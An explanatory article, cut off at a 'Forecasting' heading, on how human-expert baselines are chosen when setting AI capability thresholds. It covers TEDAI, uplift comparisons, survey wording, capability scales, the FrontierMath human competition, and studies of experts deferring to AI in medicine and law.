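# Human-expert baselines for AI capability thresholds when experts themselves use AI

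## What it means to compare an AI with human experts

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that, once crossed, should change a forecast, a judgement of how dangerous an AI is, or the safety measures around it. People often define these levels by comparison with human experts. One of the more exact examples is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI), which AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defined in 2024 in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. To qualify, an AI must strictly dominate top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks that a person could do remotely, while being at least twice as fast as the experts and within a factor of five of them on cost.

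In a footnote, Greenblatt limits these experts to AI systems available by January 2023. One reason is that an expert with a better AI might hand over most or all of the work to it, and the comparison would then be between the AI and itself. The other is that future humans who get a lot of help from AI could be a misleading standard for judging what level an AI has reached.

"A human expert" used to mean a person with a search engine, some reference works and ordinary software, so the phrase picked out roughly one level of performance. Now the same programmer will perform at one level with no AI, at another with an early chatbot, and at a third with an agent that can work alone for hours. An AI might easily beat her when she has no AI and lose to her when she has the agent. Anyone who claims that an AI has reached expert level should therefore provide a human-expert baseline, which is a description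 of the human performance the AI is being compared with, including who the humans are and what they have to work with.

### Why people are the yardstick

Forecasters need to describe events years ahead without knowing how the AI systems of that time will work. Human performance is useful for this because it doesn't depend on any particular AI design. Greenblatt's post describes four levels of capability. At the first two, AIs speed up the work of AI researchers by factors of three and ten. The third is TEDAI, which he includes to name the point at which human cognitive labour is totally obsolete. The fourth is "very generally superhuman" AI, which he concedes is a much less precise level and very hard to say much about.

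Safety policies have a different motive for comparing AI with experts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Governments have tried a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Computation is easy to count, but it doesn't measure what a model can do, which is the concern. If the fear is that a model could give untrained people help that only a few specialists can now give, the obvious comparison is with those specialists.

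The drawback is that specialists are a much less stable unit than floating-point operations.

### What a baseline has to specify

A complete baseline specifies the people, their tools, how much time they get, what the work costs, the tasks, and the rule for deciding who wins. Greenblatt's definition covers all six, though some only loosely. Many published comparisons cover two or three.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares human and AI scores on several benchmarks, but who the humans are and what tools they have varies between benchmarks. For a set of diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the humans were generalist physicians working without search. For a test of office tasks and another of household chores for robots, the human score is set at 100% because people do such tasks routinely. An AI that beats the physicians has outperformed generalists who couldn't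 look anything up. That result is meaningful, but it doesn't show that the AI would beat a specialist who could consult the literature. An AI that scores below 100% on the office tasks has failed at things people can do, but we learn little from this about how often a particular office worker would also fail at them.

Time and cost matter because an AI's performance can depend on how much computing power its user is willing to use while it works. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what it means for an AI to succeed at a task if it succeeds only with an "obscene" amount of computation. That question has no good answer without a budget. Greenblatt originally required the AI to cost at most half as much as the experts. He then realized that once AIs outperform top experts, employers will want fewer experts and more computing power, so wages should fall and the price of computation should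 rise until employers are close to indifferent between the two. An AI could therefore fail to stay at half the experts' cost, however capable it was. One fix he suggests is to set wages and computing prices at the levels that earlier trends would have predicted without the automation. He settled on the looser factor of five.

Cost raises the same kind of problem as tools, because the AI under test changes the human side of the comparison. The remedy for both is to keep the human side fixed.

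The comparison also depends on the tasks and the rule for winning. Suppose an AI and an expert each attempt a hundred tasks, and the AI does far better on ninety and hopelessly on ten. The AI wins on average score but loses if it has to win every task. If it has to win "virtually all" of them, the result depends on whether ninety in a hundred is virtually all, and most people would say it isn't. Because AI abilities are so uneven, an AI can meet one of these rules years before another. Greenblatt later remarked that an AI able to fully automate AI research would probably still fall below TEDAI, because TEDAI might require fixing every weakness an AI has relative to humans, including poor vision.

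The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses almost the same term with a slightly weaker rule in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). A TED-AI need only be "at least as good as" top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a tie is enough. The group also quantifies this standard by saying that a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Whether this captures the original idea is debatable, since most remote jobs don't employ a top expert, but people who disagree about whether an AI qualifies would at least be applying the same test.

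*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for the chemical and biological evaluations that AI developers publish alongside their models. Under the standard, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point. Practice has lagged behind the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three frontier model reports from spring 2025 against it and found noticeable differences, though the check covered the whole standard, not just the items on human baselines.

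### Level comparisons and uplift comparisons

So far we have discussed level comparisons, which compare the AI directly with an expert. Safety researchers also use uplift comparisons, which measure the difference that access to the AI makes (the "uplift") by comparing a person who has it with a similar person who doesn't.

Level and uplift comparisons can give different results. On a hypothetical test of laboratory planning, an expert scores 80, a novice 20 and an AI by itself 60, so the AI is well below the expert's level. With the AI's help, the novice scores 70, an uplift of 50 points, and the expert scores 82, an uplift of 2. This AI should alarm somebody worried about novices, even though it isn't yet good enough to replace experts. Conversely, an AI that beats every expert may give little uplift to people who distrust it or don't know what to ask.

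Policies on weapons often combine level and uplift comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which combines the two by referring to both "expert-level" instruction and "material uplift". An AI crosses the threshold if it gives "expert-level, interactive instruction" that provides "material uplift" over other publicly available research or tools, enough for a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. The review criticizes the provider for never defining how much uplift is material. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which draws on several developers' policies, takes "material" to mean that the uplift is statistically significant and of meaningful size. This helps, but someone still has to decide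 which sizes are meaningful.

An uplift comparison also has to specify which tools the baseline includes. "Without the AI" might mean without any AI, or without this particular AI but with all the others. If "publicly available tools" include last year's chatbots, then every new release strengthens the baseline, and each new model can look like a small step even when the steps add up to something dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes this criticism of frontier safety policies. It argues that most of them compare new models with existing ones, which could gradually normalise risks that nobody would have accepted at the outset.

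A developer can fairly reply that a model adds little danger of its own if criminals can already download something just as good. Both points can be true, because the developer's concerns the effect of a single release and the other concerns the total risk.

Greenblatt's main scale, which he calls AI R&D labour acceleration, is also an uplift measure. It measures how much faster an AI company's employees would have to work, with only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023, to help the company's research as much as the AI does. If they would have to work three times faster, the AI is a "3x AI". The measure assumes that the company can spend as much on running AI assistants as it spends on salaries, and that people have a reasonable period, such as six months, to learn to use them. A threefold acceleration of labour doesn't triple the pace of AI progress, because research also needs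 computing power for experiments.

Greenblatt thinks this scale becomes less helpful once AIs have made human researchers obsolete, partly because the systems of that period are so hard to picture. A simpler difficulty is that uplift describes an effect on a person's work, and at the top of the scale the person no longer does any. A level comparison like TEDAI still makes sense there, provided that the human baseline is held fixed.

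### "Unaided machines"

Older definitions mostly didn't say what tools the humans had. The best-known is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), from the surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

"Unaided" in this definition describes the machines, not the humans they are compared with. AI Impacts elsewhere glosses HLMI as AI that can do all this "unaided", so a machine with a human helper doesn't count. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fuller wording, which instructs respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. That wording doesn't mention the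 workers' tools.

So a respondent could picture a worker with no AI, a worker with the tools people had on the day of the survey, or a worker in some future year with whatever AI exists by then, possibly including the machine in question. In 2016 the first two were nearly the same, but by October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, they had begun to differ.

In that 2023 round, the researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 round. The newest round moves the date to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts collected those answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate almost two years of rapid progress. About 10% of the invited researchers responded, and AI Impacts suspects the sample has too few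 people from the leading AI companies.

Nobody can tell from the answers how much leaving tools unspecified affects these dates. If respondents in each round pictured the workers of their own day, the human baseline rose between 2016 and 2024, and the forecasts moved earlier despite that. If they pictured workers without AI, the baseline stayed the same.

Some evidence suggests that wording matters a great deal in these surveys. Grace and colleagues also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, again specifying unaided machines and comparing them with human workers. The 2023 forecast was 2116, 69 years after the HLMI date, although one would expect the two dates to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In the newest round the gap is still 56 years. Tools probably don't explain it, because both questions leave tool use unspecified, and the researchers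 say they don't know what does. Since two descriptions of nearly the same event can produce such different answers, it would be rash to assume that respondents all fill in a missing detail the same way.

Adding the word "today" to a definition can largely settle which tools the human has. In a June 2018 survey of the American public, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* asked when machines would perform almost all of today's economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". This limits the human to 2018 software, however far off the forecast date is. But the definition leaves out cost and speed, and it sets a much lower bar than Greenblatt's. Read literally, it lets a machine pass at surgery by outperforming someone with no surgical training.

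## Which experts count: median, top or a group

GovAI's definition would be harder to meet if, for surgery, it compared machines with the median surgeon instead of the median human, but even that bar would be too low for some purposes.

Suppose an AI plans research better than the median researcher at an AI company but worse than the company's best one. The best researcher is still useful because she can reject the AI's weaker plans and suggest better ones. If the company runs thousands of copies of the AI, her judgement about what they should all work on may be more valuable than before. So an AI can be better than most of a profession and still benefit from human help, and a threshold meant to mark the point where people have nothing left to add has to compare the AI with the best experts.

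That is why TEDAI refers to top experts. The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning to a narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which it describes as "making all human researchers obsolete". This AI must choose research directions and experiments as well as a company whose human researchers were all as skilled as its best one. An earlier definition, in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, also used the best human researcher but required more speed and cheap copies. For programming, the Project uses a group as the baseline instead. Its "automated coder" must be as productive as a company's entire human coding staff working without AI.

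Even the best individual expert may be too low a bar. An AI could outscore every expert and still miss things that one of them would have caught, because different experts fail on different problems. Strictly, experts are obsolete only if no available person or team would improve the AI's work, which is harder to test than whether the AI scores higher.

For other purposes, a top expert is the wrong comparison. A hospital that wants an AI to read routine scans should compare it with the radiologists who would otherwise read them, few of whom are the best in the world. The OECD links its AI capability indicators to human abilities to help policy makers gauge AI's potential role in education, work and everyday life. Ordinary practitioners do most of that work, so forecasting job losses only once AI beats the top expert would be too late. If the concern is that a chatbot could help an amateur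 make a weapon, the baseline should be an amateur without the chatbot.

### Human groups on one capability scale

The choice of group can move the date at which AI passes "human experts" by more than two years. The clearest illustration builds on a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for comparing AI models that never took the same tests. The method assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

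score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI warns that a score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that this index also had no human baseline at launch.

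For *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (March 2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on benchmarks, sorted the people into groups, and treated each group as if it were another AI model. It then extended the trend in the best AI models' capabilities in a straight line to estimate when the best models would pass each group.

| Group | Who is in it | Capability | When AI passes it |
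|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Several experts, with their results combined | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer | Elite performers, such as the best player of a game | 4.53 | October 2027 |

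On the unrescaled scale, GPT-5, the strongest model in the Lab's data, came out at 2.81, above the domain expert and below the committee. To illustrate the units, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.54 and an α of 1, the domain expert would score 50%, the skilled generalist 27% and the top performer 88%.

On these estimates, AI reached expert level in May 2025 if "expert" means a PhD-level specialist, and is expected to reach it in October 2027 if "expert" means an elite performer. Two people who agree about every AI model tested could therefore still differ by 29 months on when AI reaches expert level, because they define "expert" differently.

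The ordering in the table depends on leaving some benchmarks out. The Lab removed eight of the 38, including HellaSwag and ARC-AGI, because their designers had made them easy for people and hard for AI. With those benchmarks included, the average human ranked as more capable than the domain expert. This happened because crowd workers had mostly taken the common-sense tests, which count as very difficult because AI models used to fail them, while the specialists had mostly taken hard science exams. Removing the eight is defensible if the aim is to measure technical skill. But the table then covers only tasks where AIs and people find roughly the same things difficult, and human experts are unlikely to keep their advantage longest on those tasks.

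The human data are also very limited. Most groups are based on two to four scores, from studies that differed in the time, incentives and tools they gave people. The top-performer group is based on two scores, both 90%. One is from the top player on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark, and the other is from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. These scores are weak evidence of elite human ability. The Lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for AI to pass this group, but that interval leaves out the uncertainty about where the group belongs on the scale, which is probably the larger problem.

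The domain expert baseline is only slightly better supported. Two groups of PhD-level experts took GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and scored 81% and 70%. One of the committee's two scores, 79.6%, is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, but the Lab entered it as if it were a committee's exam score.

The size of the gaps isn't very informative either. The top performer is about two points above the domain expert, who is one point above the skilled generalist, but this doesn't show that the last step is twice as hard. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the intervals and a 15-point gap needn't represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale.

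One reader objected to the Lab that AI can't have passed average humans and experts, because both are still employable. The Lab replied that real experts had taken its tests and done worse than the leading models, though it had already cautioned that these benchmarks leave out the ambiguity and long, iterative work of real jobs. Both have a point, but the reader's matters more for a threshold about obsolescence.

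The Lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), written in late August, includes newer models and replaces the single scale with four. One of the four, made up mostly of older question-answering benchmarks, says little about current systems because nobody had run its most characteristic tests on a frontier model. On the other three, the newer models stand in very different places:

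- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, AI has probably passed every human group. The best model scores 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, against 81.2% for specialists. But every model since 2023 also sits above the human groups on this axis, which suggests that it rewards breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.
- On agentic tasks, where a model works through a long job, the best models are only now reaching the skilled generalist. The trend would take them past the committee of domain experts by mid-2027.
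- On abstract puzzles, the best models are around the level of the skilled generalist. The trend would take them to the domain expert by spring 2027 and past the top performer by mid-2028.

These results come from six of the ten runs of the statistical model. In the other four, which fit the data equally well, AI is below the average human on puzzles but close to passing every human group on agentic tasks. The analysis also predates GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, so it may not reflect what the best models can do now.

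The Lab could get stable results only by assuming that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at every skill, and that a committee is at least as good as any of its members. These assumptions are reasonable enough, but they mean that the follow-up partly assumed the human hierarchy rather than finding it. Some scores were also assigned to different groups between March and August, although nobody had retaken a test. The Olympiad gold medallist's 90% moved from "top performer" to "domain expert", and a score of 89.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, moved from "domain expert" to "high school top performer".

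### The FrontierMath competition

A single event can also produce several human baselines. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025) describes a competition that Epoch AI held at MIT to measure human performance on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and any programming language, but not generative AI.

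Seven of the problems were general ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch had chosen to suit the participating experts. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved and one for each general problem, plus a bonus point for each area in which they solved at least one problem. The winners received $1,000.

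Most teams scored from 13% to 26%, and the average was 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the best AI system on the benchmark, solved 22%. It therefore scored above the average team but below the strongest. The margins were small, since 22% of the 23 problems is five and 26% is six.

Epoch also counted a problem as solved if any of the eight teams had solved it, which raised the human score to about 35%, or eight problems. As with the company that has the excellent researcher, the AI outperformed the average team but not the group, since it solved five of those eight problems and no others.

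Epoch thought the fair human figure for this set of problems was between 20% and 30%, which put the AI's 22% inside the range. The 19% average is probably too low, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced areas. The 35% figure counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, which is too generous because it gives humans eight attempts at each problem while the AI got one.

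A further adjustment moves the figures again. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark at the time. Epoch reweighted the results to match the full benchmark:

| Score | On the competition's problems | Reweighted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average human team | 19% | about 30% |
| Solved by any human team | about 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | about 37% |

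The right-hand column is doubtful because o4-mini-medium scored 19% on the actual full benchmark, about half of what the reweighting implies. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their level, in which case the human figures in that column are also too high.

Time is a bigger concern, because a team of five working for four and a half hours has only about one person-hour per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field multiple hours, and the hardest take days. The competition therefore shows what talented people can do under time pressure, and top mathematicians with a free week would presumably do much better.

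AI scores have since passed all these figures. Claude Fable 5 gets 87% on the three tiers that the competition drew from, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. It gets 88% on Tier 4, which is harder and wasn't in the competition, and OpenAI claims 98% on that tier for its own model in *GPT-6 Astra*. The human and AI scores aren't strictly comparable, because the teams worked from the problem set as it was before Epoch's major update of June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. But no plausible correction would raise 19%, or even 52%, to 87%. In 2025 the choice among these baselines determined whether AI had beaten the humans, but now it affects only when we say it did. AI might still fall short of a baseline of top specialists with unlimited time, but nobody measured one at MIT.

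The Lab's capability scale also uses the any-team figure of 35% as the committee's other score. The Lab describes committee scores as majority votes or team averages, but 35% is neither. If the Lab had used the 19% average instead, and the benchmark's α were 1, the capability implied by that score alone would be about 0.83 lower, which is more than the committee's total lead of 0.43 over the domain expert.

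### How "top" depends on the population

The term "top experts" is ambiguous unless the comparison group is specified. The best programmer in an office of ten and the best in the world are both top programmers. The skill level within a baseline can also vary unnoticed. One contributor to the AI Futures Project's forecast says that, as he understands it, the people who set the human times for a well-known series of AI evaluations differed in skill, and the more skilled people tended to do the longer tasks.

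The Project's definition of a superintelligent AI researcher makes the dependence easy to calculate. The gap between this AI and the top human researcher at an AI company must be twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one. To give "gap" a meaning, the Project converts ability into standard deviations. It finds the percentile p that the AI would occupy among the company's researchers, and then defines

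s = Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The median researcher, at the 50th percentile, has s = 0. Someone at the 84th percentile has an s of about 1. The definition requires

s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median)),

and since s(median) is 0, the AI needs an s three times that of the top researcher.

If the best of a company's 100 researchers is at the 99th percentile, her s is 2.33 and the AI needs 6.98. At a company with 1,000 researchers, the best is at the 99.9th percentile, with an s of 3.09, so the AI needs 9.27. An AI with an s of 8 would be superintelligent by the first company's standard but fall well short of the second's, even if both companies recruit from the same pool of talent. The larger company has more chances to employ somebody extraordinary, and the definition triples the resulting difference in s.

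No real workforce contains anyone near these levels. On a normal distribution, an s of 6.98 corresponds to roughly one person in 700 billion, and 9.27 to about one in 10<sup>20</sup>. The Project therefore asks readers to imagine sampling without limit from whatever process produced the company's researchers, for instance by drawing on parallel Earths. This defines the percentile, but nobody can check whether human ability would follow a normal curve that far out.

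The population's spread of ability matters as well as its size. Two companies with 100 researchers each will both require an s of 6.98. But if one hires only from a narrow elite, its standard deviation may represent a much smaller difference in ability, in which case the same s would describe two quite different AIs.

Artificial superintelligence has to excel at virtually all cognitive tasks, and applying the same rule to all of them would set higher bars for larger professions only because they have more members. The best of a million has an s of about 4.75, so the bar would be 14.26 in a profession of a million people, compared with 9.27 in a profession of a thousand. The Project tries to prevent this by redefining the "median professional" as the median that would result if everyone who took the SATs, the American college admission tests, had trained professionally for the task. Every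 profession then has the same hypothetical population, so neither its size nor how selective it is should affect the bar.

This is a sensible repair, but it replaces a testable group with an untestable one, because we have no way to find out how well the median SAT-taker would perform after full training in neurosurgery. The change probably also raises the bar in selective professions, because that person would presumably be worse than today's median neurosurgeon, which widens the gap that the AI has to double. The Project defines the new population only for the median. Its stated reason for the change suggests that the best human should come from the same pool, but if "the best human" still means the best person working in the field, the size of the profession still affects the result.

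## What goes wrong when the expert can defer to the AI

Even when everyone agrees on who the expert is, the result depends on whether she may defer to the AI under test, that is, accept its output as her own answer for all or part of a task. Greenblatt called this an "edge case" in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. Few experts could have handed over most of their work in 2024, but many can now, so it is now common.

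### Why the AI can tie but never win

Let A be the AI's expected score on a set of tasks, meaning its average over many runs. Suppose an expert has access to the same AI and can defer to it without spending any time, money or effort.

If the expert defers to the AI on every task, her expected score is A, the same as the AI's. If she always knows when the AI is wrong and she is right, she can replace those answers and keep the rest, so her expected score is at least A. In both cases, the AI's expected score can't exceed hers, even if the AI becomes more capable, because she can use its better answers too.

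The self-comparison problem arises even when an expert defers to the AI on only some tasks. If the expert hands over nine tasks out of ten, the baseline compares the AI with itself on those nine, and the result depends entirely on the tenth.

Real experts make mistakes about when to defer. To allow for this, let T be the assisted expert's score. Let G be the number of tasks gained, which she gets right and the AI alone gets wrong, and let L be the number lost, which she gets wrong and the AI alone gets right. Then

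T = A + G − L,

so the AI wins only if L is larger than G. The margin between them, T − A, is simply G − L. The AI's ability affects this margin only indirectly, because a better AI leaves the expert fewer tasks to gain and more to lose.

Suppose there are ten tasks. The AI solves eight of them. The expert working alone solves six, including one that the AI fails. So both can solve five of the tasks, only the AI can solve three, only the expert can solve one, and neither can solve the last. If she has access to the AI, her score depends on how she uses it:

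| What the expert does | Gained (G) | Lost (L) | Her score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 1 | 3 | 6 | AI wins by 2 |
| Overrides it three times, once rightly and twice wrongly | 1 | 2 | 7 | AI wins by 1 |
| Defers on every task | 0 | 0 | 8 | Tie |
| Overrides it only when she is right | 1 | 0 | 9 | Expert wins by 1 |

Only the expert's judgement about when to trust the AI differs between rows, and this is enough to turn a clear win for the AI into a loss. She could score above 9 if she and the AI together solved the task that neither can solve alone.

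### What a tie shows

A tie shows that the expert added nothing overall, which an employer who pays her to check the AI's work would want to know. But she may still have had something to add. The expert who always defers scores 8, the same as the AI, although she could have solved one of the tasks it failed. She would also have tied if she had made one good override and one bad one.

We learn even less from a tie about how capable the AI is. An expert who always defers would tie at 10 with a successor that solves all ten tasks, and at 3 with an AI that solves only three. A top expert wouldn't defer to an AI that bad, so in practice a tie suggests that the AI is fairly good. If her judgement were perfect, a tie would mean that the AI solves every task she can solve, but this only sets a minimum. An AI that solves the same six tasks as she does would tie with her, and so would one that solves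 all ten and thousands more that no human has solved.

This makes TEDAI impossible to reach if the experts can defer freely and without error, because a tie isn't strict dominance. A tie would satisfy the AI Futures Project's weaker version, but it could come long after the AI had overtaken experts working alone. On the ten tasks, the AI is already two ahead of the unaided expert but still loses to an assisted expert with perfect judgement.

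### Speed and cost become measures of overhead

Deference also distorts TEDAI's speed and cost conditions. If the experts can use the AI, whether it is at least twice as fast as they are depends mostly on how much time they spend passing tasks to it and dealing with its answers.

Suppose the AI takes ten minutes on a task, and the expert spends two minutes handing it over and fifteen reading the answer. She needs 27 minutes, so the AI is 2.7 times as fast and meets the condition. If she submits the answer unread, she needs 12 minutes. The AI is then only 1.2 times as fast and fails, although the answer is the same. If the AI takes ten hours on a task, the 17 minutes of handing over and reading add little to the expert's time, so the AI fails again. A condition meant to exclude slow AIs would therefore exclude AIs for being able to do long tasks by themselves.

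The cost condition, by contrast, becomes too easy to meet. If an expert runs the AI on every task, her total cost includes both the AI and her own time, so the AI alone is always cheaper and automatically meets the condition.

This overhead can be substantial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of research on doctors and language models, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases. Help from GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about 119 seconds per case.

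Unequal computing budgets can also distort the comparison. An expert who can run the AI five times on a programming task could use automatic tests to pick the best attempt, without understanding any of the code. She would probably beat a single run of the AI, but the AI could also pick the best of five attempts if it had the same budget.

### Do assisted experts match the AI?

In experiments, experts with free access to an AI have often done worse than the AI alone, even though they could always accept its answers. The argument so far has relied on the assumption that they would do at least as well.

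The best-known evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found, 74 qualified, yielding 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

The meta-analysis combined results from different tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

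The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that shortfall is about 5 points.

One research team found both patterns using the same experimental design and equally accurate AIs. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, so L exceeded G by four per hundred reviews. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%, so G exceeded L by 17 per hundred pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits both results.

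If the pattern holds for experts, it undermines the assumption in the cases that expert-based capability thresholds are about. Those thresholds concern AIs at or above the expert's level, and people tended to make the AI's results worse when it was at or above their own level.

But these experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Few used generative AI, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. The participants ranged from doctors to online crowd workers, and many weren't experts.

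The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. The 420 included papers barely overlap with the earlier set, but the results are similar. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with eight outlying experiments removed.

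The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also restricted the analysis to peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the AIs in it are probably well behind today's. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular profession.

### Medicine

Some of the clearest evidence that experts with access to an AI don't always match it comes from doctors. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians diagnostic cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, although this comparison was exploratory. Physicians with access could therefore have scored about 90% by copying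 its answers, rather than 76%.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix this by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. Their trial of 70 physicians used the same format and scoring as the earlier one. A customised GPT-4 made its own diagnosis, then summarised where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, while others gave theirs first and could then revise it.

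Doctors scored 75% without the AI, 82% when they saw its opinion second, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored highest, at 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract, but its lead over the assisted doctors wasn't statistically significant. Since the AI's figure comes from only 30 responses, we can't tell from the trial whether the doctors slightly improved or slightly worsened the AI's performance.

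Everett and colleagues also noticed in the transcripts that when the doctor had gone first, the doctor's answers seemed to influence the AI's diagnosis, even though the AI had been instructed to analyse the case before considering them. This is a further problem for the formula, because an expert who defers may not get the answer the AI would have given on its own. Her expected score could then be below A even if she accepts everything the AI says.

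There is also good evidence that combining doctors' diagnoses with an AI's can improve accuracy. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) reports that, on over 2,000 written cases, mixed groups of physicians and language models did better than individual physicians, single models, groups of only physicians, or groups of only models. The researchers combined the diagnoses of each group's members, so no doctor had to decide when to defer to an AI.

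*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Abels and Lenaerts found much the same in 2025 for mixed groups of 2 to 16 members. This is probably because people and AIs make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of research on AI forecasting, notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's can add more to a group than a stronger one who duplicates the others. Likewise, the expert in our example is useful because she can solve one of the ten tasks that the AI can't, even though she solves two fewer than the AI overall.

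### Law

In one experiment, law students working with an AI did slightly better than the AI alone, which did better than students without it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 students to check whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements. Half of the job was finding a date or an amount in about 55 pages of documents. Some students had an assistant, built on GPT-4.1, that gave a verdict on each requirement and cited the relevant passages.

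Averaged across the seven requirements, students without the assistant were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. Students with the assistant beat it on six requirements, by at most about three points, and lost on one (91% to 93%). The researchers didn't show that the overall advantage was statistically significant. But students with the assistant weren't clearly worse than the assistant alone, as they would have been if the pattern from 2024 had held.

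The citations may be the reason. Checking a quoted date against the original page takes much less time than finding the date, so the students could catch mistakes without redoing the work. They were also about 26% faster than students without the assistant. It is unclear whether experienced court staff would get the same benefit, since the students were new to this kind of case.

### Forecasting

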